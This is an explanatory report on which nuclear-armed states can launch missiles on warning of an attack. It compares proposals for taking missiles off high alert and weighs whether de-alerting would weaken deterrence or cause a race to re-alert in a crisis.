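The published risk estimates assume that a leader might fire missiles before any enemy warhead has landed. That assumption fits some of the nine nuclear-armed states better than others. American officials keep the option but deny relying on it. Russia can launch on warning and its doctrine now allows it, but experts disagree about whether its commanders would normally wait for enemy warheads to explode first. China seems to be acquiring the ability. There is little public evidence that the other six have it.

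*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert in January 2026. Nearly all were American or Russian. Many were on submarines, which don't need to fire early, so the total is a poor guide to the pressure to launch on warning. The estimates have also become harder to check. The United States and Russia stopped exchanging public data on their forces in 2023 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025), and the treaty that required the exchange expired in February 2026.

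The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates of deployed warheads, meaning those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| Country | Deployed warheads | Launch on warning | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | Able to do it, and doctrine allows it | Doctrine is public; normal procedure is disputed |
| United States | 1,770 | Keeps the option but denies relying on it | Policy is public; war plans are secret |
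| France | 280 | No need for it | Inferred from the make-up of its forces |
| United Kingdom | 120 | No need for it | Inferred from the make-up of its forces |
| China | About 34 | Apparently building the ability | Mostly American intelligence |
| India | About 12 | No clear sign of it | Inferred from how it stores warheads |
| Pakistan | 0 | No clear sign of it | Inferred from how it stores warheads |
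| North Korea | 0 | Threatens immediate retaliation | Law is public; procedures are unknown |
| Israel | 0 | Unknown | Government keeps its arsenal ambiguous |

### The United States

The United States keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos, ready to launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What is Hair-Trigger Alert?* (2014) gives the number as 450, so the force has shrunk, but the remaining missiles are as ready as before. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both campaigned on ending hair-trigger alert, but neither did so as president.

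In his 2013 guidance, Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning, because a surprise disarming attack had become very unlikely. But he also told planners to keep the ability to launch under attack on the president's order. It is not publicly known what they changed as a result.

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, states that the United States can launch during a nuclear attack but does not rely on doing so, because its forces can absorb a first strike and still retaliate. Carter and Reagan described U.S. policy in similar terms.

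The claim about retaliation is believable because about 970 American warheads are on submarines, more than twice as many as in the silos, though some of those submarines are in port at any time. The formula is meant to leave open what a president would do after a convincing warning.

The Trump administration has not replaced the 2022 formula with a new public review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that there would be no formal posture review. He called the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "very good", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. Declaratory policy is what a government says publicly about when it might use nuclear weapons. Under the first-term version, published in 2018, the United States might consider using them after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks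 on the warning system. A president could therefore consider a nuclear response to an attack on warning satellites before any sensor had reported a missile.

The Pentagon is instead conducting a less formal strategy review. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) predicts that the review will put more weight on limited nuclear options in regional wars and less on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy or disable an enemy's nuclear forces before they can strike. Colby has called regional nuclear war a greater danger than a surprise mass strike, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026).

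Both ideas would weaken the case for launching on warning. Damage limitation depends on launching quickly, because a missile aimed at a silo has to arrive before the silo is empty. Launching on warning is meant mainly to deter a surprise mass strike. But neither Colby nor Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said much about strategic forces when they previewed the changes in August, so it is only a guess that the review will reduce the role of launch under attack.

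Other changes could make launching on warning more attractive. With the treaty gone, the United States could return stored warheads to its ICBMs. Kristensen and Korda count about 400 that it could use, enough to double the number in the silos, which would give American leaders more to lose by waiting. The silos are likely to stay in use for decades. The next ICBM, Sentinel, is at least four years late, and the Air Force now has to keep the Minuteman in service until at least 2050.

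### How Soviet leaders planned to respond

Podvig argues that Moscow did not rely on launch on warning, and his case starts with a dispute in the late 1960s. Soviet missile designers were promoting rival designs that implied different plans for fighting a nuclear war. A high-level commission settled the dispute, which insiders called the "small civil war", by recommending that the country ride out an attack and then retaliate. Officials also considered launch on warning and rejected it.

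Podvig gives two main reasons. American missiles in the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos, so enough ICBMs would survive to retaliate, provided commanders could still send them orders. Soviet radars were also too close to the country's borders to detect an attack in time for leaders to make a decision. Satellites could have given independent evidence of an attack, but he thinks they would not have added much usable time.

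The command system that followed from this choice let leaders react to a warning without launching anything. In peacetime, the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. During a suspected attack, the procedure would probably have gone like this:

1. The warning system sent an alarm to the General Staff, with a label such as "a single target" or "a massive launch".
2. The duty officer there set up a conference call that probably included the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
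3. If they agreed, they sent a preliminary command from their briefcase terminals. This opened the channels through which a launch order could travel, but it did not order a launch.
4. The General Staff waited for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders then decided whether to order a launch. They could also decide not to, for example if a single explosion looked like an accident.

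Leaders could send the preliminary command fairly readily because it did not commit them to a launch. A false alarm that reached the third step would have removed an important safeguard, but the missiles would have stayed in their silos unless something exploded. The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to order retaliation if the attack had killed the leadership, so leaders were under less pressure to act before they could be killed.

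The plan allowed for very heavy losses. According to one Soviet document that Podvig cites, the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, and thought the surviving launchers could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Even under the later plans to launch during an attack, commanders would have waited for the first explosions.

The known incidents fit this account. Nobody started the launch procedure after the false warning of a Chinese attack in 1978, or after a similar mistake in March 1979, when a computer treated the path of an American missile used for calibration as real. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 missile force command centres. Officers at all but one recognised the mistake and did not obey. This is reassuring about their judgement in peacetime, but it also suggests that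 they might have hesitated over a real order.

### Does Russia rely on warning now?

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, disagreed with Podvig. From the 1990s he argued that Soviet and then Russian commanders relied on launching on warning because American missiles threatened both their silos and their command posts. He thought they relied on it more after the Soviet collapse, when fewer submarines went to sea and fewer mobile missiles left their garrisons.

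Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian general, gives Blair some support. He wrote in *Stabilizing Decisions* that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever stated that it would rely mainly on riding out an attack, and that both Russia and the United States still planned for launch on warning. In his account, leaders would decide only after radars had shown where the missiles were heading, but could still launch before the first warhead landed. He also urged both countries to stop practising such launches, which implies that Russian forces did practise them.

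The lack of a public statement proves little, because the Soviet government did not try to explain its procedures to the Americans. Dvorkin's evidence about planning is harder to dismiss. But he also thought that Russia invested in mobile missiles and submarines to guarantee that it could retaliate after an attack, which fits Podvig's account. The two men may be describing different parts of the same system, Dvorkin an option in the plans and Podvig what commanders would normally do.

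President Vladimir Putin seemed to side with Dvorkin in October 2018. He told an audience in Sochi that Russia would use nuclear weapons only when it was certain that an attack on its territory was under way, and that this certainty would come from the warning system, which tracks missiles and works out where they will land. He called the response an *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*. By Gennady Khromov's definition, such a strike starts only after the first explosions, but Putin's description required only sensor data. He may have been speaking loosely, or the term's meaning may have changed since Khromov's time.

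Russia's official doctrine now explicitly includes warning of an attack among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. The 2020 version lists "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" against Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version adds reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles and other air and space weapons. Podvig notes that the text does not require the attack to be nuclear, and that Russia may or may not be able to detect a massive air attack reliably. The 2024 addition therefore gives Russian leaders more kinds of warning that they could misjudge, including some from sensors that may be less dependable.

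Podvig doubts that the procedures have changed to match. Russia may have published these conditions to make an attacker less sure of what would happen, and he thinks the main reasons for riding out an attack still apply. His argument is only partly convincing, because American missiles became much more accurate after the 1970s and one of the reasons he gives for the original choice no longer applies. The location of the radars and the ability of mobile missiles and submarines to survive are better arguments, because they still make waiting safer for Russia than a hurried launch.

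Russia's behaviour in 2014 is weak evidence for Podvig's view. According to Dvorkin, Russia's last working warning satellites failed that year. A government that depended on launching at the first warning would presumably have treated replacing them as urgent before the last ones failed. Dvorkin's description offers another explanation, though. If leaders would decide only after receiving radar data, they could tolerate the loss of the satellites for a while.

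Russia could therefore launch on warning, and it wants other countries to know that it might. Soviet practice suggests that in peacetime its leaders would more likely send the preliminary command and wait, but this inference is weaker for a crisis. If Russia did switch to acting on sensor data alone, the risk would be greater because it has removed a human check. Ryabikhin writes that the satellite system's designers eliminated the visual channel that let operators assess a launch for themselves. In 1983, the visual picture had not confirmed the computer's alarm. The designers argued that experts had written and tested the algorithm, while operators had less training and might be emotional.

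### China's early warning counterstrike

For decades China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which made a quick launch impossible. The Pentagon now thinks that China is preparing to launch on warning. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, reviews the latest assessment, which describes an "early warning counterstrike" capability, another name for launch on warning.

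According to a Pentagon report, China's infrared satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. If an American ICBM took 30 minutes to arrive, Chinese leaders and crews would have about 26 minutes left after the alert. A submarine missile that took 15 minutes would leave them 11 or 12, and they would have to fit any radar check, the decision and the launch into that time. The Heritage Foundation, citing the same report, says that China probably added two of these satellites in 2024 and early 2025. Russia may have helped, since in 2019 Putin named early warning as an area of cooperation, according to Baev (2026).

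China has also built three large fields of silos, with room for up to 320 missiles. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 of the silos now hold solid-fuel ICBMs, which need no fuelling before launch. In December 2024, Chinese forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as they would have to in a launch on warning. In other exercises, they have practised launching missiles before an enemy strike could reach the launch units. The Pentagon expects China to keep refining and practising launch on warning for the rest of the decade, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

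China is probably building at least the option to launch on warning, judging by its satellites, silos and exercises. How much of the system works is less clear. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists monitors the silo fields in commercial satellite images and has not found enough evidence to confirm that 100 silos are loaded, though the Pentagon may be using secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check. The Pentagon has also reported that corruption led to faulty equipment, including malfunctioning silo lids.

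Whether China's missiles carry warheads matters more than any of this for the danger of a false alarm. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had deployed perhaps 34 of its 620 warheads in January 2026, and they know of no public evidence that the missiles in the new silos carry any. If those missiles normally carry no warheads, a false alarm on an ordinary day could not lead to a nuclear launch from the silos. The danger would rise in a crisis, when China might load warheads quickly, and could rise during exercises if some missiles carry warheads then.

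Experts also disagree about how carefully China would check a warning. The Pentagon thinks China's large radars can probably corroborate the satellites, which would make the system similar to the American and Russian ones. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, conclude that China probably does not require two kinds of sensor to agree before launching. Both could be right, because China could have radars that can confirm an attack without requiring that confirmation. Richter and Tom think Beijing prefers to filter out false alarms with better technology rather than with political or procedural checks, which might slow the response.

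In November 2025, China repeated its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Launching on a correct warning would arguably keep that pledge, because the enemy would already have fired. But if China launched on a false alarm, it would be using nuclear weapons first while its leaders believed they were retaliating. The danger is greater because China has shown little interest in a missile launch notification agreement with the United States. Such an agreement could help officers on both sides recognise a test.

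American officials have tended to assume the worst about China's intentions. Gebara told Congress that the new posture and China's growing arsenal would give Beijing "new options for nuclear coercion". Kristensen and Korda think China more likely wants to make sure it can retaliate. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) acknowledges that China might abandon its no-first-use pledge or try to match the American arsenal, but says these are not necessarily the most likely outcomes. China's silos are as easy to find as American ones, so making sure it can retaliate is reason enough to want a counterstrike capability, and the motive makes little difference to the risk of a false alarm.

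### The other nuclear-armed states

Britain and France have warheads on high alert but no land-based missiles to lose. All of Britain's nuclear weapons are on submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol, and France has submarines and aircraft. Leaders in London or Paris could wait for explosions, find out who was responsible and retaliate days later. Their main concern is keeping submarines at sea. Britain's boats are old and their maintenance has run late, so patrols that lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s have stretched to between 150 and 200.

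India and Pakistan are neighbours, so missiles fired by one could reach the other within minutes, leaving hardly any time to act on a warning. Kristensen and colleagues believe that Pakistan stores all its warheads apart from its missiles and that India does the same with nearly all of its warheads. This rules out an immediate launch in normal times. India may be moving away from this practice, because it has started to put missiles in sealed canisters and may occasionally send a submarine to sea with about 12 warheads.

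The more immediate danger in South Asia is that one side will mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one. India and Pakistan both have missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. In May 2025, Indian conventional strikes hit Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts think have nuclear roles. Both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional, but in another war the defender might not know what an incoming missile was carrying or whether it was aimed at nuclear forces.

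North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads, and outsiders know very little about how it would decide to use them. A law it passed in 2022 allows nuclear use if its leaders judge that an attack is approaching, so they would not have to wait for a missile launch. The law also calls for an immediate and automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. North Korea may be exaggerating its readiness to discourage an attempt to kill its leaders. It has not explained how it would recognise an attack, or who would check that a report of one was true.

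## What would taking missiles off alert involve?

De-alerting means making physical or procedural changes that add anywhere from hours to months to the time needed to launch a missile. To prevent an inadvertent launch, the delay only has to last longer than the false alarm. If officers detect what looks like an ICBM attack and nothing has exploded half an hour later, the attack was not real. A missile that needs two hours of work before launch is therefore as safe from a false alarm as one that needs two months. Longer delays also give governments time to back out of a crisis, are often easier for the other side to check, and bring weapons closer to dismantlement.

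### A switch in the silo

The quickest method uses a safety switch that every Minuteman III silo already has. Maintenance workers turn the switch, which is in an underground equipment room, before they start work on a missile. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, this opens a circuit so that a launch command cannot ignite the first-stage motor. The launch crew, several miles away, can still monitor the missile. To take a missile off alert, workers would turn the switch to the safe position and leave it there.

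In 1991, crews needed no more than two days to do this to 450 older Minuteman II missiles. Bruce Blair estimated that, with enough crews, the Air Force could do the same to 450 Minuteman IIIs in about half a day, and that reversing it would take as long. But if commanders posted workers at the silos during a crisis, they could have a few missiles back on alert within minutes. This is one reason the Union wants the war plans changed as well.

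The switch would also stop most unauthorised ICBM launches. If a rogue launch crew or a hacker in the command network sent the order, the missile's motor would not ignite. The switch would not affect submarine missiles.

However, nobody outside can see the switch. In *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a review for the American weapons laboratory Sandia, Karas (2001) doubted that inspecting a sample of silos would be enough. Unless a country handed over detailed missile designs, inspectors could not be confident that a disabled part had no backup.

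Russian missiles would need other methods. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) describes several. Crews could remove the device that makes high-pressure gas to open a silo's lid, so that opening the lid would take a large crane. They could remove the battery that powers the guidance system in flight, or replace the nose cone with a flat cover that would keep the missile from flying. Russia also keeps truck-mounted missiles in garages with roofs that slide open so the missiles can be fired from inside. Altering the roofs would prevent that. Karas added that the trucks must still be able to drive away and hide, because a missile stuck in its garage is an easy target.

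A cruder idea is to pile earth and rocks on the silo lids so that crews would need a bulldozer to clear them. Karas pointed out that a country could fool checks from space by faking the pile or making it light enough for the lid to push aside.

### Taking off the warheads

If a missile's warhead is in storage, neither a frightened president nor a rogue officer can use the missile. Karas estimated that crews would need hours to days to ready one missile again, and weeks to months to ready a large number. Reinstalling the warheads takes longer than transporting them. He quoted Blair's view that the United States would need years to rearm its whole ICBM force without more equipment and trained crews.

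Inspectors can check for missing warheads more easily than for an open circuit. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut both countries' long-range forces, inspectors could already look at the front end of a missile to verify how many warheads it carried. Karas suggested adding remote monitors to the silo doors, so each side would know at once if the other began opening many of them.

Storage is the harder problem, because a few well-aimed weapons could destroy much of a country's arsenal if its warheads were kept in a depot. In a later paper, *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, Blair proposed spreading the warheads out instead. The United States would keep 225 unarmed Minuteman missiles in their silos and put their warheads in 225 adjacent silos. Each of 11 submarines would carry unarmed missiles in 11 tubes and their warheads in 11 more. If Russia took comparable measures, each country would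 have about 500 warheads in reserve and would need days to weeks to put them back on missiles.

Blair would move warheads to depots only later, and only if all five long-established nuclear powers took part. He also wanted inspectors to account for every warhead. Karas saw little point in monitoring stored warheads, because a country might have spares elsewhere and inspectors would have to check the missiles anyway. He wanted to know whether a missile could be launched, which inspectors can find out by looking at it. But Blair also worried that a handful of hidden warheads might be enough for a surprise attack on the depots.

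Cost has been another obstacle. A Russian analyst cited by Karas complained that each disarmed missile would need an electronic device to imitate its warhead so that operators could keep testing the missile. Karas was not entirely persuaded, because Russia had already agreed to disarm most of these missiles under START II, a treaty that never took effect.

### Slower and more distant submarines

Proposals for submarines deal both with how quickly they can fire and with where they patrol.

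In 1997, about half of the American submarines at sea were on modified alert, meaning they were on their way to their launch stations. Blair and colleagues wrote that crews needed about 18 hours to bring such a submarine to full readiness, doing jobs such as removing flood plates from the launch tubes. They proposed keeping most submarines on modified alert. In his later paper, Blair suggested delaying any launch by about 24 hours by sending submarines on patrol without inverters, electronic devices that fit on the launch tubes. American crews could also remove the missiles' guidance systems and store them on board, but Russian crews couldn't do this because they can't reach their missiles from inside the submarine.

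These measures would prevent a hasty launch, but they would only slow down a rogue crew, which might be able to undo them at sea. The other side would also have to trust that the measures were in place.

Keeping American submarines at least a day's sailing from any position within range of Russia would give Russian officers more time to identify a false alarm. This is why the measure did well in the 2013 simulation.

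Podvig (2004), in *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, argued that nobody needs to verify such a limit, because submarines that are out of range cannot join a launch on warning whether or not the other side knows where they are. That is true of the submarines' own missiles, but the main benefit of distance is the extra time it gives the other country, whose officers can use it only if they believe the submarines are far away.

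Karas described a way to reassure Russia without exposing the whole American submarine fleet. Russia would name one submarine, which would have to surface within a few hours. Observers would fly out to confirm its position, then wait an agreed time before reporting it. This might work, but it would be expensive and the navy would strongly oppose it. Russia could not easily do the same, since its submarines patrol close to home and carry long-range missiles.

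### Waiting for the first explosion

*No Launch on Warning*, by the Canadian physician Alan Phillips, proposes changing the orders without changing the hardware. Under the proposed rule, nobody could launch a missile until a nuclear weapon had exploded.

In his sketch, officers who thought a warning might be real would tell the launch crews to prepare and would contact the president. The president would decide what to do if the attack proved genuine, and headquarters might then send the silos half of the launch code. Detectors near military bases and large cities would report any nuclear explosion. If one occurred at the time the warning system had predicted, headquarters would send the rest of the code without consulting the president again, and missiles could launch within about a minute. If the second half never came, the crews would stand down.

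This would stop an inadvertent launch in every false alarm described so far, because none of them involved an explosion. But *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a RAND researcher's slides (Mosher, 2004), lists an accidental nuclear explosion on a country's own territory among the events that leaders could mistake for an attack. Phillips's rule would cover most such cases, because it requires the explosion to coincide with a predicted impact. It would not help if another country launched one missile by accident and it hit at the predicted time. The president's conditional order would then take effect, so the order would need to distinguish between one explosion and many.

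Phillips thought the rule would remove perhaps 90 percent of the risk of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, but he gave no calculation. He also claimed that if only one country adopted it, the risk of war from a false warning would fall by about half. That follows only if both countries are equally likely to launch by mistake.

A president could cancel the rule with a single order. Phillips saw this as an advantage, because it makes the change easier for the military to accept. But a president could also cancel the rule during the kind of alarm it was meant for. Deleting the launch-on-warning options from the war plans would be harder to undo. Blair estimated that returning to the old procedures would take many days. Neither change would reduce the risk of unauthorised launches, because the missiles would still be ready to launch.

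### Off alert in secret

Most plans for taking missiles off alert assume that each side should be able to see what the other has done. Podvig argued in 2006 that this is a mistake if the goal is to prevent an accident. A disabled missile cannot be launched accidentally, whether or not a foreign inspector has seen it. And if both sides can see missiles go off alert, they can also see them being put back on alert, which might set off a race to re-alert in a crisis.

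He therefore proposed that each country keep its entire force off alert most of the time, without revealing when. It would regularly put missiles back on alert. An attacker could never be sure of catching the missiles off alert, so it would have to assume they were ready. A country could adopt this policy alone and without announcing it.

Podvig wanted to take the whole force off alert because a partial stand-down leaves missiles that leaders could still launch in a false alarm. Other analysts had suggested that each side keep only about 500 warheads on alert, partly because they believed neither side could then carry out a disarming strike. Podvig calculated that fewer Russian missiles would survive an American first strike under that arrangement than with the forces of 2005, so Russia would have as much reason as before to launch early.

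Podvig acknowledged that his scheme would probably need new technical methods, and that designing them might require secret knowledge of the command systems. The silo switch is out of sight, but satellites might detect crews driving to hundreds of silos to turn it. Secrecy would also keep the public from knowing whether a government had adopted the policy or later dropped it.

### The main plans

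The best-known plans combine these measures in different ways, and they disagree about who should go first.

Blair and two colleagues wanted the American president to act first by ordering crews to use safety switches to disable all the Minuteman III missiles, take the warheads off the larger MX missiles and put submarines at least 24 hours from launch. The United States would also store its W88 warheads, the submarine weapons best able to destroy Russian silos. It would still have up to 576 warheads hidden at sea. Blair and his colleagues expected Russia to respond by disabling its own silo and truck missiles, and thought both countries could do most of the work within a year or two.

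RAND's plan was slower. *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2003) summarises a seminar where Mosher and his colleague Lowell Schwartz presented it. They had studied ten options, including missile defences and devices to destroy a missile after launch. In the plan's first year, the United States would pull its submarines back and reduce the readiness of 150 ICBMs, about a third of the total. Russia would join over the following years. Mosher accepted that the Navy would never withdraw its submarines voluntarily and that a president would have to order it.

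In 2015 Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, published a plan from a commission of retired officers and other experts. Under the plan, the United States and Russia would give up launch on warning immediately and take 20 percent of their forces off alert within a year and the rest within ten years. A later agreement would commit every nuclear-armed country to keep its weapons off high alert. James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, chaired the commission, and the retired Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin was a member. In *How to Avert a Nuclear War*, Cartwright and Dvorkin (2015) suggested leaving detailed verification until relations improved.

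A year later, the Union of Concerned Scientists proposed a smaller step, in which the United States would take only its ICBMs off alert, without waiting for Russia.

Under the RAND and Global Zero plans, most missiles would stay on alert for years. At first, Global Zero's plan would protect against a false alarm mainly through the promise to give up launch on warning. The Union's plan and Blair and colleagues' plan would physically prevent the launch of nearly all American ICBMs from the start.

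### What governments have done

Governments have taken missiles off alert quickly once before. On 27 September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, President George H. W. Bush ordered American bombers, the 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten submarines off alert, which took only a few days. A week later, the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines.

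The episode shows that de-alerting is technically feasible and doesn't require a treaty. It is weaker evidence that governments will de-alert missiles they want to keep, because the American missiles were already due for elimination under START I. Arkin and Norris noted in *Nuclear Alert After the Cold War* (1993) that such steps had given the impression that nuclear forces in general were on lower alert. Yet 468 of the 550 American ICBMs were still on alert in 1998, according to figures Karas collected.

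In 1994, presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. The agreement added very little safety. Crews can reload the target coordinates within seconds, so it would not delay a launch that leaders had ordered. It might not help with an accidental launch either because, according to Blair and colleagues, a Russian missile without a programmed target would automatically switch back to its wartime target.

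The two governments also tried to make false alarms easier to resolve. In September 1998, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share data on missile launches from their warning systems. The plan grew into a proposal for a joint centre in Moscow, but the centre never opened. Such a centre might have cleared up the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, but Podvig doubted that it would help in a serious crisis, when each side would have reason to distrust the other's data. The Americans also planned to process their data before sharing them, which could have made Russian officers suspect tampering.

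RAND proposed a more direct check, using heat, noise, motion and video sensors around each silo to show the other country whether a missile had left. The sensors could not show whether a submarine had fired. Podvig feared that a sensor showing no launch might itself raise suspicion, if officers who believed they were under attack concluded that someone had tampered with it.

International pressure has had little effect. In December 2007, the UN General Assembly voted 139 to 3 for a resolution calling for lower nuclear readiness, with the United States, Britain and France against. It has passed similar resolutions several times since, but they are not binding. A working paper for the 2015 Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty called for the treaty's nuclear-armed members to report every year on the readiness of their weapons. The conference ended without an agreed final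 document.

Representative James McGovern introduced a resolution in the US Congress in 2023 that included a call to end hair-trigger alert. But Congress's annual defence acts have repeatedly barred the Pentagon from spending money to reduce the alert level of ICBMs, so a president who wanted to use the silo switches might first have to get the law changed.

Verifying compliance has also become harder. Blair and colleagues relied on START I inspections, and Cartwright and Dvorkin expected to work within its successor, New START. That treaty's inspection rights ended when it expired in February 2026. For now, the most practical measures are the silo switch, a rule against launching before an explosion, and Podvig's secret stand-down, because a country can adopt them alone and they work without inspectors.

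### The measures compared

The times below are for the whole force unless the table says otherwise.

| Measure | Time to reverse | Can the other side check it? | Inadvertent launch | Unauthorised launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 de-targeting | Seconds | No | No effect | No effect |
| No launch before an explosion | One presidential order | No | Stops it while the rule holds | No effect |
| Blocked or disabled silo lids | Hours or more per silo | Partly, with inspections | Stops it for ICBMs | Makes it much harder |
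| Silo safety switch | Half a day to two days | Poorly | Stops it for ICBMs | Makes it much harder |
| Submarines on modified alert | 18 to 24 hours | No | Stops it for submarine missiles | Slows it |
| Submarines kept out of range | A day or more | Yes, with difficulty | Gives the other side more time | Slows it |
| Guidance or power parts removed from ICBMs | Hours to days | Partly, with inspections | Stops it for ICBMs | Makes it much harder |
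| Launch-on-warning options deleted from war plans | Many days | Poorly | Makes it much less likely | No effect |
| Warheads stored in nearby silos or tubes | Days to weeks | Yes, with joint monitoring | Stops it | Makes it extremely hard |
| Warheads stored in depots | Weeks to months | Yes, but every warhead must be counted | Stops it | Makes it extremely hard |
| Podvig's secret stand-down | Not specified | No, by design | Stops it while missiles are off alert | Depends on the method |

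## Would de-alerting weaken deterrence or make a crisis more dangerous?

De-alerting would make a mistaken launch less likely, but it might make a deliberate attack more likely. In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010), Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, takes both dangers seriously and argues that the debate has stalled because each camp worries mainly about one of them. The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review considered lower alert rates and rejected them.

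Most of the objections to de-alerting depend on how well a country could retaliate after absorbing an attack, so they are weaker for the United States than for Russia or China.

### Would it invite a first strike?

The Heritage Foundation argues that alert missiles deter a first strike because they may be launched before it lands. If they needed hours of work before launch, an enemy would know they would still be on the ground when its strike arrived. Some kinds of de-alerting would also create easier targets. Ford notes that submarines whose warheads were stored on land would have to return to port to load them, and even conventional weapons could destroy the submarines there.

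Supporters of de-alerting reply that no attack on silos could disarm the United States, because its submarines at sea would survive.

Many silos might survive too. In *Launch Under Attack: A Sword of Damocles*, MIT researchers Montoya and Kemp simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American silos, assuming that every Russian missile worked and that no explosion disrupted the warheads that followed. When Russia fired one warhead at each silo, about 205 missiles survived. When it fired all its deployed ballistic missiles, sending three or four warheads at each silo, about 102 survived. That attack used 1,386 warheads to destroy about 298 missiles.

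Montoya and Kemp conclude that waiting would hardly weaken the American response. They estimate that if the United States launched all 400 missiles on warning, it would need 300 for Russian silos and bases, leaving 100 for other targets. After an all-out Russian attack, most of those silos and bases would no longer matter, and 102 missiles would be available for the other targets.

These results depend heavily on how accurate Russian missiles are. Podvig used this formula in 2006 for the chance that one warhead destroys a silo:

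P = a × (1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²))

Here a is the missile's reliability, R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and CEP is the radius within which half the warheads land. Podvig assumed 90 percent reliability and a 5 percent chance that the first explosion would disable the second warhead. For a large Russian warhead, R is about 380 metres. The table applies his method to an attack that uses two such warheads against each of 400 silos.

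| Accuracy (CEP) | Chance of destroying a silo | Missiles left |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m, Podvig's figure for older Russian missiles | 65% | 140 |
| 220 m, his figure for the most accurate Russian ICBM of 2005 | 94.6% | 22 |
| 100 m, his figure for the best American missiles | 98.5% | 6 |

If Russia's missiles became as accurate as America's, very few American silos would survive an attack. Submarines are therefore a better answer than silos to the objection that de-alerting would weaken deterrence, because Russian accuracy does not affect them.

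The silo calculations also support giving up launch on warning more than they support de-alerting. The surviving missiles in Montoya and Kemp's simulation are still on alert, so a president could use them at once. If crews had turned the safety switches beforehand, somebody would have to travel through fallout to each surviving silo to turn the switch back. Unlike giving up launch on warning, de-alerting could therefore leave the United States unable to use most of its surviving ICBMs.

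### Would a smaller alert force remove the temptation?

Podvig bases his case against keeping about 500 warheads on alert on each side on a comparison with the forces of 2005. He assumed that the attacker took Russia by surprise, knew roughly where its mobile missiles were, and caught all its submarines in port.

| Force under attack | Land-based missiles | Expected to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2005 | 524 | 7 |
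| Russia, 500 warheads, mostly in silos | 140 | 2 |
| Russia, about 500 warheads, mostly on mobile missiles | 329 | 4 |
| United States, 2005 | 500 | 116 |
| United States, 500 warheads | 116 | 6 to 28 |

The cut doesn't help Russia because it removes targets along with the weapons aimed at them. After attacking Russia's land-based missiles, the smaller American force would still have 233 to 296 warheads for command posts, submarine ports and bomber bases. American leaders would be better off than Russian ones because 192 American submarine missiles would survive in every version.

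Podvig warned against treating these averages as proof that a disarming strike would work. He also left out some arrangements that would protect Russia better, such as spreading its warheads over more missiles or sending more submarines to sea, because the Russian military had already rejected them. His result therefore applies to the cuts governments seemed likely to make, and a different 500-warhead force might do better.

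### The race to re-alert

The 2010 review warned that an adversary might attack before the United States had finished re-alerting its missiles. Ford compares this danger with the start of the First World War. Germany's war plan required it to win victories before Russia's large army was ready, so once one power mobilised, the others felt they had to act.

If two countries had de-alerted their ICBMs, a race to re-alert them might begin with one country sending crews to its silos as a precaution. The other country cannot tell whether this is a precaution or preparation for an attack, so it sends its own crews. Both governments know that whichever country finishes first can fire its ICBMs while the other still can't.

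De-alerting would give leaders more time between a warning and a launch, but Ford argues that they might have to decide much earlier in a crisis whether to take a step that looks like preparation for war. If missiles are always ready, leaders need to raise the alert level only when they want to send a signal, as the United States did during the Middle East war of October 1973. Ford also expects countries to compete over how quickly they can re-alert, and to hide a few ready missiles. Bruce Blair, a leading advocate of de-alerting, acknowledged that crews without recent practice would make more mistakes if they suddenly had to return to high alert.

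David Wright, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, replies in *Nuclear Weapons and the Myth of the “Re-Alerting Race”* (2016) that the United States would have no good reason to re-alert its ICBMs in a crisis. He argues that its submarines would deter an attack and that having the ICBMs ready would only add to the risk of a mistaken launch. He therefore wants the president to eliminate the launch-on-warning options as well as take the missiles off alert, since without plans to launch on warning there would be no need to rush the missiles back to readiness.

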